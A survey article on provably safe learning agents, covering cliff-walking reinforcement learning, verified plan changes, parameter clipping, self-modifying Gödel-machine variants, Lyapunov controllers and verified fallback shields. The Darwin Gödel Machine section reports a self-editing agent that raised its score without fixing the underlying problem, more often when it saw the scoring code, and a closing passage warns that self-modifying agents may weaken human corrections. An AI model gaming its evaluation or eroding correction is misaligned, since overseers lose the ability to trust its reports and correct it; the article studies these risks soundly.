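# Provably safe learning agents and safe interruptibility

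## Learning agents and what it means to prove one safe

A provably safe learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour with experience, and whose designers have restricted its learning or actions so that they can prove a safety property about it. The property can be simple, such as never deleting a file that has no backup. The idea goes back to the 1990s and draws on automated planning, the formal verification of software and above all reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. One strand of the work concerns interruption, where people need to take control of the agent temporarily without teaching it the wrong lesson. Every proof in the field depends on assumptions about the world, and most of the restrictions make the agent less useful.

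### A robot beside a cliff

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare two learning methods on a gridworld, a toy task on a board of squares. The board can be drawn as four rows of twelve squares. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The robot loses one point for each move, unless it moves into the cliff, in which case it loses 100 points and returns to the start.

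The agent is the program that picks the moves, and the environment is everything outside that program, including the board and the robot's own motors. At each step the agent receives a state, here the robot's square, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen so far. For this robot, a table with one arrow per square is enough. The whole task is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot reached its square. If the robot's battery ran down as it walked, the designer would have to add the charge level to the state, because the square alone would no longer be enough.

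The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Sutton and Barto leave this task undiscounted (γ = 1). The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, so its value is −13. A detour along the top row takes 17 moves and has a value of −17. With γ below 1, later rewards and penalties count for less, and their weight falls quickly. At γ = 0.9, a 100-point penalty for falling on the fortieth move counts for only about 1.6 points at the start. A distant harm may therefore lower an agent's value too little to make the agent avoid it.

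An agent that starts without the map has to estimate values from experience. That calls for exploration: trying actions that do not look best, in order to learn what they do. A common recipe is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, which Sutton and Barto set at 0.1. One of their two methods, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it adjusts one entry:

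Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. The other method, Sarsa, uses the same formula but replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

This detail determines which route the robot learns. Suppose α = 0.5, and an earlier fall from a square on the lip has lowered the estimate for "down" there to −50, while all other estimates are still zero. The robot steps right onto that square, and its next random move is down again. Under Sarsa, the estimate for the step right drops to −25.5, because the update uses the estimate for the next move the robot actually makes. Under Q-learning, it drops only to −0.5, because the update uses the estimate for the best action on the new square. Sarsa is an on-policy method,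 which means it learns the value of the behaviour actually followed, including random missteps. Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of another policy, in this case the best one, whatever the robot does.

So Q-learning settles on the lip and Sarsa on the detour, and in Sutton and Barto's runs Q-learning collects less reward even though it has found the better route. The robot can fall from eleven squares, by moving right from the start or down from any of the ten along the lip, and at each one it has a 2.5% chance of making that move at random. About one attempt in four therefore ends in a fall. The robot loses some 33 points per completed walk to falls, while the shorter route saves it four. If the designer gradually lowers ε to zero, the accidents stop and both methods end up on the lip. The difference between the methods also matters for interruptions, because a human takeover,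 like a random move, is something the robot's own best policy would not have chosen.

### A "do no harm" law, and what learning does to it

The call for provable safety is older than most of these methods. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to make part of Isaac Asimov's fictional law, that a robot may not injure a human being, computable. Their examples were mundane. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files.

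Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint they named "dont-disturb". The designer writes down a condition, such as "every file has a copy on tape", and no action in the agent's plan may make the condition false for anything that met it at the start. The agent need not fix existing violations, so no two such constraints can contradict each other. Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner can add a step to prevent the violation, such as copying the file first, or it must drop the action and look for another way. If there is no other way, the agent refuses the order. For less important matters of tidiness, they had a weaker constraint, "restore", which need only hold at the end of the plan and which direct orders override.

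This guarantee is real but narrow, because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They called weakening these assumptions the most important open problem.

Their planner also does not learn, and learning creates a separate problem. In the cliff example, suppose an engineer loads the robot with the top-row policy and verifies it by model checking, an automatic search through all reachable states of a finite model to see whether a property always holds. Here the search follows the policy's arrows through eighteen squares, none of them in the cliff. The engineer then switches Q-learning on, with the estimate for every untried action at zero. All the known routes lose points, so their estimates are below zero and the robot prefers untried actions.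 Before long, some of the arrows point over the edge. The proof was correct, but it covered only the original arrows, which learning has since changed.

In March 2002 AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, made "Safe Learning Agents" one of the nine symposia at its spring meeting in Palo Alto. The ten papers listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* range from control theory for reinforcement learners to adaptive software in cars, and one of them already has "value alignment" in its title. Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, stated the difficulty there about as clearly as anyone has since. Verification can cover learned behaviour only if somebody has also verified every new behaviour the agent might acquire, or at least every likely one, and this is most plausible when the agent can vary only within a limited range. (Verifying again after each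 change, as Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, had proposed, is another way to meet the demand.)

Bryson and Hauser approached this problem through animal learning. Cotton-top tamarins repeatedly reach for food behind a transparent pane even when the box has an open side, but they can learn to use the opening if they first practise on an opaque box. Bryson and Hauser hypothesised that such failures to learn may protect an animal's established, reliable habits. The paper describes a research programme more than results, but its engineering argument does not depend on the hypothesis about animals. In 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed "safe learning", meaning no fatal mistakes during the learning phase, among the recurring problems for future general-purpose AI.

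### The three parts of a guarantee

Checking Bryson and Hauser's condition one policy at a time is impractical for this robot. The robot chooses among four moves on each of 37 squares, so it could come to follow any of 4³⁷ policies, about 1.9 × 10²².

Only eleven combinations of square and move lead into the cliff. If those eleven are forbidden, every remaining policy is safe, however randomly the robot explores. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot has learned. The robot starts outside the cliff, and every permitted move from a square outside the cliff ends on another square outside it.

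A guarantee is a proved statement about an agent's behaviour that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. It needs three parts: a property (the robot never enters the cliff), a model of the world (the map is right, and moves go where the robot aims them), and a limit on what the learner may become or do (the ban on eleven moves). The ban does not guarantee that the robot avoids the cliff if the map is off by one row, or if the robot can learn to edit the list of banned moves.

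Restrictions usually reduce an agent's reward or usefulness, but this ban doesn't, because it leaves the 13-move route open. If the engineer trusts the map only to within one row and so closes the lip as well, the shortest remaining route takes 15 moves, and the robot loses two points on every walk. Restrictions also limit what an agent can find out, which is harder to notice. As Sutton and Barto point out, any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in general has to keep trying every action in every state, including stepping off the cliff. If one of the ten cliff squares hid a bridge, the restricted robot would never discover it. In a shorter version of their paper, Bryson and Hauser acknowledged that "safe" and "adaptive" are generally in opposition, and said they expected their safe agents to miss some useful behaviours.

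### Never, rarely, not too much, or eventually

Guarantees also differ in strength. The ban on eleven moves gives the strongest kind, a property that is never violated, and so does "dont-disturb" within its assumptions. A slippery floor shows why a designer might accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose one move in a hundred veers off at a right angle to the intended direction, with either side equally likely. Even the sensible first move, up from the start, then has a 0.5% chance of ending in the cliff. The robot can still follow a policy that never falls. It can push left against the wall, where a slip can only carry it up or nowhere, and wait for a slip that carries it up. This takes 200 moves on average, so the robot would lose about 200 points a walk to avoid an expected loss of half a point.

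Most people would rather accept a violation with probability at most δ. With δ set at 1% per walk, the robot may step straight up and take the 15-move route one row above the lip, where its total risk is about half a percent. It may not walk along the lip, where the risk is a little over 5%. It matters whether δ applies to each walk or to the robot's whole working life, because a risk of half a percent per walk becomes a chance of more than 99% of at least one fall in a thousand walks.

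A bound on regret is a different sort of statement. Regret is how much worse an agent does than a chosen comparison policy, usually added up over time. Suppose someone proves that after K walks the robot's regret against the best policy on a dry floor is at most 100√K points. After 10,000 walks that allows 10,000 points, which averages only one per walk but is enough for about a hundred falls. The bound limits harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes it. If the designers had set the penalty for a fall at ten points, the same bound would allow several hundred falls.

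The weakest kind of guarantee holds only in the limit. For example, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every combination of state and action and its step sizes shrink in a suitable way. This result implies nothing about the first million walks. Safe interruptibility is also a guarantee of this kind. It means that interruptions during learning do not, in the limit, change what the agent learns to do when left alone.

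### Five places to put the restriction

Whatever strength of guarantee designers aim for, they have to decide what to restrict, and the proposals offer five options. Designers can restrict the learning steps, so that the agent makes only those changes to its plan that provably preserve a verified property. They can restrict the set of policies it can represent, so that no setting of its internal numbers produces a policy that walks off the edge. They can filter its actions, as the ban on eleven moves does, and a verified component that does this for a learning agent is called a shield. They can have the agent hand over control on unfamiliar ground to a mentor, a trusted human or program that chooses the action in its place. Finally, they can restrict what the agent learns from interruptions, which are temporary takeovers in which it has to follow a policy its designers chose. A robot that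 people keep carrying back from the edge should not learn to treat being carried as part of how its environment works.

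## Learning steps that preserve a verified property

In the cliff example, the engineer's proof stopped applying once learning changed the policy. Gordon worked out two remedies for agents whose plans are small enough to write out in full. One is to check the property again after every change, and the other is to permit only changes that cannot break it.

### Two rovers and a lander

Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. The agent's current state determines which actions it may take. Each arrow has a logical condition that specifies which combinations of the agent's and its teammates' actions move the agent along it. The plan doesn't specify which permitted action the agent picks, so it represents the set of all infinite action sequences that start in an initial state and follow the arrows. A plan satisfies a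 property if every sequence in the set does.

Gordon's example is a planetary mission. Rover F collects samples far away and hands them to rover I, which brings them to lander L. The lander receives material, transmits data to Earth or pauses. At each time step, all three act at once, observe what the others did and move to their next states. To check a property of the whole team, a program combines the three agents' plans into a product plan and searches every state the team can reach. Each state in the product plan is a triple, such as (F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting).

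She studied two classes of property. An Invariance property has the form □¬p, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so p never happens. In the mission, rover I must never deliver while the lander transmits, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data:

□¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

A Response property has the form □(p → ◇q), where ◇ means "eventually", so every trigger p must eventually lead to a response q. For example, if F delivers, the lander must eventually receive. Gordon's model checker confirmed both properties for the original plans.

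Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander adapts by deleting L-transmit from its permitted actions. This change needs no new check, because deleting an action only removes sequences from the set, and the model checker has already covered all those that remain. The same reasoning applies to any property of sequences. It holds for Response properties even if the deletion cuts a path between a trigger and its response, because any endless sequence that remains was in the original set and so still contains the response.

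If a deletion leaves the agent with no possible next step, the plan has no infinite sequences left and trivially satisfies every property, even though it is useless. Gordon pointed out that the learner has to check separately for such plans, but left finding an efficient check to later work.

### Which changes are safe

Gordon's agents learn by evolution. A program makes random changes to plans and keeps the variants that perform well enough. Once the agents are in the field, it makes one change at a time. The four elementary changes are deleting an arrow, adding an arrow, narrowing the condition on an arrow and widening the condition on an arrow. The program can also combine two of these to move an action from one arrow to another that leaves the same state.

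Deleting and narrowing preserve every property, for the reason just given, but adding and widening may not, because the new arrow or condition might include the forbidden action.

Gordon proved that an operator is guaranteed to preserve Invariance properties exactly when it cannot make any new action or state reachable. Redirecting an action onto an existing arrow meets this condition, because the agent could already take the action in that state and could already reach the state the arrow leads to. So does "stay", which redirects the action into a loop back to the agent's current state. Redirecting the action onto a new arrow does not, because that arrow may lead to a part of the plan that was previously unreachable.

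However, redirection can break Response properties. Suppose every action a must eventually be followed by d. In the original plan, b takes the agent to state 2, where e keeps it in place and a moves it to state 3, and d always follows. The stay operator redirects a into a loop at state 2. The agent can then do b and repeat a forever without d ever occurring, even though the old plan ruled out none of the individual steps. Gordon shows more generally that an operator is not guaranteed to preserve Response properties if it can introduce a new endlessly repeating sequence.

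The problem is worse when each agent keeps and changes its own plan. In the original mission, if F delivers and I receives while L transmits, I switches to its delivering state and L simultaneously switches to receiving. Suppose L applies stay to its own plan and remains in its transmitting state. Nothing new becomes reachable in L's plan, but in the product plan the team can now reach a triple in which I is delivering and L may still transmit, and they can break the rule on the next step.

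| Change to a plan | Invariance (□¬p) | Response (□(p → ◇q)) | Same guarantee when agents change separate plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or action, or narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved | Yes |
| Redirect an action onto an existing arrow or a loop | Preserved | May break | No |
| Add an arrow, widen a condition, or redirect an action onto a new arrow | May break | May break | No guarantee to keep |

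The only changes that are always safe are those that remove behaviour. An agent restricted to these changes can cope with a broken transmitter but can't learn to use a new instrument.

### Rechecking only what changed

For the other changes, the agent has to verify again, and the computation needed for a full check grows quickly as plans are combined. Combining three 45-state plans gives a product plan of 91,125 states, and combining ten gives one of about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Gordon therefore wrote incremental algorithms that start at the states where the change occurred and at first follow only the altered action. This is enough for both classes of property because changing an arrow affects only what can happen from that arrow onwards.

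When the change widens a condition in a single plan, the check can be much shorter. Suppose the agent could already move along an arrow by taking action y, and may now also take z. For an Invariance property, the program only has to test whether z is forbidden, because nothing else has become reachable. For a Response property, z must not be a new trigger. If y was a response, z must be one too, because some earlier trigger may have depended on y. Any change that passes this test preserves the property, but some changes that would preserve it are rejected.

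Gordon reported speedups of up to half a billion times, the largest with the test for Response properties. She generated random plans for three agents, with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, so that the property held at the start. She then widened one condition in the product plan and timed full verification and the short test on a Sun workstation. Over 30 runs, full verification took an average of 2,870 seconds and the short test about six millionths of a second.

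The comparison makes the short test look better than it is. Half of its verdicts at that size were false alarms. Full verification also did much more, finding every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, while the short test only returned a yes or a no. In another set of runs, Gordon changed individual agents' plans at random, and none of the changes caused a violation. In those runs, rebuilding the product plan and rechecking a Response property took 0.77 seconds in full and 0.09 seconds incrementally, a speedup of about eight. Gordon still argued that an agent with the short test can try a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes, so discarding some good ones is acceptable.

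Her method doesn't handle plans with probabilities. It also doesn't handle deadlines, so a response counts however late it comes. The properties concern only the order of actions, and the proof assumes that the agents observe one another correctly. The proof would still hold if the lander's "receive" action had stopped working.

### Approved regions for neural networks

A neural network has no arrows to delete. Its policy depends on a large number of numerical parameters, and one training step can shift most of them at once. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, approve a region of parameters in advance. They start with a network that already behaves safely on one task and compute a box around its parameters, which gives each number an allowed range, such that every network inside the box is provably safe on that task. The network then trains on a new task, and after each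 step the program clips any parameter that has left its range. The technique for computing the box comes from Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. (Designers can also demand proof for updates to an agent's model of the world, which matters for shields.)

The designers must list the unsafe actions for each state, but they don't need to specify where actions lead. Suppose a state has k safe actions, and together they hold more than k/(k+1) of the network's probability. Then the most likely safe action has more than 1/(k+1), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the network's top choice is safe. To prove this for the whole box at once, the program passes ranges of values, rather than single values, through the network layer by layer.

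Anisimov and colleagues tested clipping on Frozen Lake, a gridworld with holes in the ice. They trained networks on one four-by-four layout and retrained them on another. After retraining without restrictions, the networks chose safely in 88% of the old layout's dangerous states, but only 10% of their walks there avoided the holes. A common method that penalizes changes to the old parameters raised the share of safe walks to 60%. With clipping, every walk on the old layout was safe, and the networks learned the new layout just as well. On an eight-by-eight lake, the clipped networks did slightly worse on the new task.

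The guarantee covers only the old layout, so the agent may still fall into new holes while it learns where they are. It also assumes the agent always takes its top choice, which excludes random exploration.

Both approaches restrict what the agent can learn. Gordon's approach requires a plan small enough to search and a learner that makes only the listed kinds of change. SafeAdapt works on a network, but someone still has to list the dangerous states. If the best policy for the new task lies outside the box, the agent will never find it.

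### Self-modification only with proof

Gordon's proofs show that a change preserves a property, but not that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proves the rewrite useful. According to a later overview, *2006* (2007), the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its environment, and with a utility function that defines what it should maximize. While one part of the program works on its task, a proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it will raise utility.

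The machine must prove that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search and perhaps finding another rewrite later, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem. Because the proof takes all later alternatives into account, Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, even one that destroys the proof searcher.

That optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function doesn't penalize deleting a file, the machine may correctly prove that it should delete the file. A designer who wants Gordon's kind of guarantee has to build the property into the utility function or also require a proof that the property holds.

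Such proofs are hard to obtain in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible to prove most changes beneficial without restrictive assumptions. They give the example of a new testing tool for an AI programmer, which may only confuse the underlying model if it was designed for a different setup. A faster proof searcher wouldn't solve this by itself, because the machine also needs accurate axioms about how the model will react.

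### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system is a coding agent built around a fixed language model. The agent edits its own Python code, including its tools and workflow, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best version's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The improvements carried over to a newer language model, with which the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

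The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the Gödel machine's guarantee entirely. A new version only has to run and still be able to edit code to enter the archive from which later versions descend. It may score worse than its parent, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept such versions because they might lead to better ones. They also warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour. In a side experiment, they rewarded agents for no longer faking tool use, and report that one agent improved its score without solving the underlying problem. This happened more often when agents could see the scoring code.

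The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places this system in a line of work with the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole lineages are. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the procedure that proposes changes can itself be changed.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) recover part of the guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their program freezes each proposed change and compares it with the current version on fresh samples. It starts with a lifetime error budget δ and allows the k-th test an error probability of at most δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second gets about 0.8%, and the infinite series adds up to 5%. The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most 5%, however many changes the program tries.

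In one demonstration, the program proposed a lower learning rate for an image classifier it was training. Over 25,000 paired comparisons, the new version was 11.9 percentage points more accurate, so the program adopted it. The next proposal had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the program rejected it. In a larger experiment, the program tuned a routine for numerical integration. When it adopted whatever looked better in a quick screening, it made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the full test it made none, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also made no errors and took somewhat less effort, so the lifetime budget brought no visible benefit in this experiment.

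The budget also makes the program more conservative as it goes on. In a simulated setting, a modest but real improvement would pass an ordinary 5% test 29% of the time, but by the tenth test under the budget it would pass less than 5% of the time.

This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's. Wu and colleagues don't compare a change with all future alternatives, so they give up global optimality. Their bound concerns an average score, so a change that occasionally causes a disaster can still pass if it does well enough the rest of the time. The evaluator, the test data and the error budget must also stay out of the program's reach, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite anything. Passing the test doesn't show that the modified agent will still generalize from new data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies this question, and the answer depends on bounds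 on what the agent can represent.

The samples also have to be a fair basis for comparison, which is hard to ensure when an agent generates its own data and helps to build its own evaluator. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a system for this situation, with statistical gates similar to Wu and colleagues' around a fixed language model. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the guarantees hold in such a loop. In single runs on 52 SWE-bench tasks, the parts of the system that Sengupta ran live raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta left out the gate that is meant to check edits to the agent's own prompts and tools because it took too long.

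## Limiting the policies and models an agent can learn

An agent that must prove or test each change to itself has to repeat that work every time. Designers can avoid this by restricting in advance the set of policies the agent could ever follow. If every policy in the set is safe, the agent will be safe whichever one it learns. A small set also makes learning more reliable, because the agent needs fewer examples to find a policy that will work on new cases. A restriction can provide either safety or more reliable learning without providing both.

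### Controllers that are safe in any order

One way to build a safe set is to give the agent a few ready-made controllers, each a fixed rule for driving the machine, and let it learn only when to use which. Checking each controller separately is not enough, because switching between them can be unsafe. Suppose controller A takes the robot along the lip of the cliff, controller B takes it along the top row, and the robot never falls under either one. Because B never visits the lip, its rule there could send the robot in any direction, including over the edge. An agent that starts with A and switches to B halfway may therefore walk the robot off the cliff.

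Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem with a standard tool of control engineering. A Lyapunov function assigns each state s a number L(s), which works like the energy or distance the system still has to lose before it reaches its target. Let T be the set of target states, and let L be positive everywhere outside T. The designer gives the agent only actions that either take the system into T or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. From any state s, the system then reaches T within this many steps, rounded up:

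L(s) / Δ

If the system were still outside T after that many steps, L would be zero or negative, which is impossible outside T. If L starts at 2 and Δ = 0.1, the system reaches T in at most 20 steps. On the way, it never enters a state where L is above its starting value. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also applies to an agent that is exploring at random or has learned the wrong things.

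Perkins and Barto proved a weaker version for systems with random disturbances. If each step has at least some fixed probability of lowering L by Δ, and L has an upper limit, the system reaches T with probability 1. The time to reach T is no longer bounded, but the probability of still being outside T shrinks exponentially with time.

Their main example is a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it can reach the top. The pendulum's energy is

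E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. E is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances upright. At an energy of exactly 2 it will coast to the top with the motor off. The energy changes at the rate ω·u, where u is the motor's torque, so pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. Perkins and Barto built two controllers on this principle, one stronger than the other, and set L = 2 − E. The agent picks one of them every second, and the motor cuts out when E reaches 2. However the agent switches, the pendulum gets to the top and never gains enough energy to swing dangerously fast.

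They compared this agent with three others that had more freedom, in 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each. Each trial had a limit of 900 one-second steps.

| What the agent could choose | Early test trials that succeeded | Longest test trial | Average time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 35.2 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | Timed out | 19.8 s |
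| Constant torque only, coasting once E reaches 2 | 82.4% | Timed out | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, no coasting | 50.4% | Timed out | 18.7 s |

The second agent had both safe controllers but still failed some trials because it didn't have to use them. The restricted agent never failed, and learning made it faster than always using the stronger controller, which takes 24.8 seconds. But it was about 12% slower than the freest agent. The pendulum gains energy slowly when it is moving slowly, so a better policy sometimes pushes against the motion to turn it round faster, which the restriction doesn't allow.

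A similar trade-off appeared with a simulated three-joint robot arm. The restricted agent ended with a higher average cost than the unrestricted agent (320 against 284), but a much lower cost in its worst test trial (2,412 against 244,510).

The method suits tasks where the agent has to bring a system to a target and keep it there. Designers must first find a suitable Lyapunov function, which usually requires knowing how the system moves. As Perkins and Barto acknowledged, designers who know this could let the agent learn in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. They conjectured that a Lyapunov function valid for a family of systems would let an agent learn safely on a machine whose exact behaviour nobody knows. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) later applied Lyapunov functions to constrained MDPs, in which the agent must keep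 the expected total of a second cost below a limit. Individual runs may still exceed the limit because it applies only to the average.

### A neural network with a verified fallback

A neural network can represent far more policies than a choice among a few controllers can, but it is much harder to verify. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best available tools failed to verify even one network from its tasks within half an hour. A learner changes its network constantly, so verifying every version was infeasible, and the paper's system, REVEL, leaves the network out of the proof.

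A REVEL policy consists of a neural network f, a symbolic policy g and a set of states φ. The symbolic policy is short enough for a program to verify. It divides the possible states into regions and uses one linear formula in each. The set φ contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and g never leads out of it, even in the worst case that the designers' model of the environment allows.

At each step, the program computes every state that could follow from the network's proposed action. If all of them lie in φ, the system takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action given by the fallback g. The check and the fallback together act as a shield. The system starts in φ and neither action can take it out of φ, so the policy is safe whatever the network's weights are.

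Learning repeats three steps:

1. **Lifting.** The program trains a network to imitate g, which gives the learner a flexible copy of a policy that it can already trust.
2. **Gradient step.** Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to lower its cost, usually over many small updates. The proof still holds, because g and φ have not changed.
3. **Projection.** The program looks for a new symbolic policy that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible. It splits a region in two, fits a linear formula to each half and keeps the coefficients inside a box of values that a verifier has shown to be safe. It then computes a new φ to go with the new g.

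The box resembles the one in SafeAdapt, except that it surrounds a few coefficients and not a whole network.

Projection matters because a fallback that never improves limits what the network can learn. Whenever the fallback g takes over, the network's choice has no effect, so the learner gets no useful information about that choice. Anderson and colleagues' regret bound, which relies on some simplifying assumptions, therefore gets worse as the fallback takes over more often.

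REVEL was tested on ten simulated control tasks, such as driving under a speed limit, getting round an obstacle and following another car without hitting it. It was compared with DDPG, a common deep reinforcement learning method whose reward included a penalty for violations, and with CPO, a method designed for safe exploration. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks, whereas REVEL's proof rules out such violations. On the pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run and DDPG 92, while on the car-racing task DDPG averaged 4,956 and CPO 22.

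This safety came with little loss of performance. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks and slightly worse on two. It beat CPO on four tasks and did slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed fallback on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In the car-following task, the version with the fixed fallback braked early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

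REVEL's main drawback was computing time. On eight of the tasks, it spent an average of 87% of its training time finding and verifying new fallbacks, although it made only five per run. On the slowest task, this took nearly eight hours, while training the network took 72 minutes.

In the experiments, Anderson and colleagues proved that the policy would stay safe from any state in φ for only a fixed number of steps. They built the first fallback and the worst-case models by hand, using the known physics of each task, and did not change the models during training. If the car ahead can brake harder than the model allows, the proof does not apply.

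### How many examples a learner needs

A smaller set also helps an agent that learns from examples, each consisting of a situation and the right answer. Let H be the set of rules the agent can choose from and |H| the number of rules in it. Suppose that H is finite and contains a rule that is always right, that the agent picks some rule that fits all its m examples, and that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

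m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a single bad rule, meaning one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

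With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a class of 2²⁰ rules, about a million, needs 370 examples, and a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules needs 13,956. Each doubling of the class adds only about 14 examples, but every extra yes-or-no setting in the agent's rules doubles the class.

The cliff robot shows that the size of a policy class has little to do with its safety. Suppose the robot learns its moves from an expert's examples. It can represent 4³⁷ policies, so the bound requires 1,118 examples. Banning the eleven moves into the cliff makes every remaining policy safe but lowers the requirement only to 1,055. A class small enough to require just 370 examples may still contain many policies that send the robot off the edge.

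A low average error doesn't guarantee safety either, because the few cases the agent gets wrong may be the dangerous ones. If only 3% of the expert's examples come from squares on the lip, an agent that makes the wrong move on all of them can still meet the 5% target. The bound also applies only if future cases resemble the examples. Once the agent steers the robot itself, one mistake can take it to squares the expert hardly ever visited. Lowering the target to one error in a million would raise the number of examples needed for the smaller class to about 18.5 million, and some errors would still be possible. Anderson and colleagues insisted on worst-case proofs because in robotics even a very improbable unsafe action can set off a chain of failures.

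### Agents that enlarge their own set of rules

The bound assumes that H stays the same, but an agent that rewrites itself may enlarge H. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* examines an agent that accepts a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Such a change can improve the agent's score on the data at hand while leaving it with too many possible rules to learn reliably from that amount of data. The paper calls this conflict the "utility-learning tension".

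For infinite classes, the theorem replaces the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The class of rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off on a number line has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can give "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. The class of rules that answer with the sign of a polynomial of degree d in one variable has VC dimension d + 1.

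The theorem is about the union of all the classes of rules the agent could reach by changing itself. It states that a sample size that works for every data distribution exists if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is K, a sample roughly proportional to K is enough to bring the measured error of every rule close to its true error. Conversely, known results show that a class of dimension k needs a sample at least proportional to k, so no fixed sample is enough if k can grow without limit.

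The claim is correct as the current version states it, with the condition applied to the combined class of all the rules the agent can reach. An early version applied the condition to each reachable class separately, which is too weak. For example, if each change leaves the agent with exactly one rule, every class has VC dimension zero. But if the agent can reach every possible rule, the combined class contains all of them and its VC dimension is infinite.

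"Unlearnable" is also used here in a technical sense, meaning that no sample size fixed in advance works for every task. An agent that requires more data before each increase in capacity may still learn any particular task eventually. Large neural networks often generalize well with far more capacity than such bounds would allow, so an agent that exceeds the capacity limit loses the guarantee but doesn't necessarily fail. The early version's proof that capacity can grow without limit relies on a utility function that rewards capacity itself, which comes close to assuming the result.

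*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human correction. It treats safety training, written principles and runtime guardrails as signals an agent has to learn from, and warns that an agent free to change what it can represent may weaken later corrections. Under the finite bound, if an agent with 2²⁰ possible rules expands to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the 370 examples that used to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% no longer guarantee anything, because the bound on the error rate is now above 100%. This is a worst case, and the theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, which real corrections rarely are.

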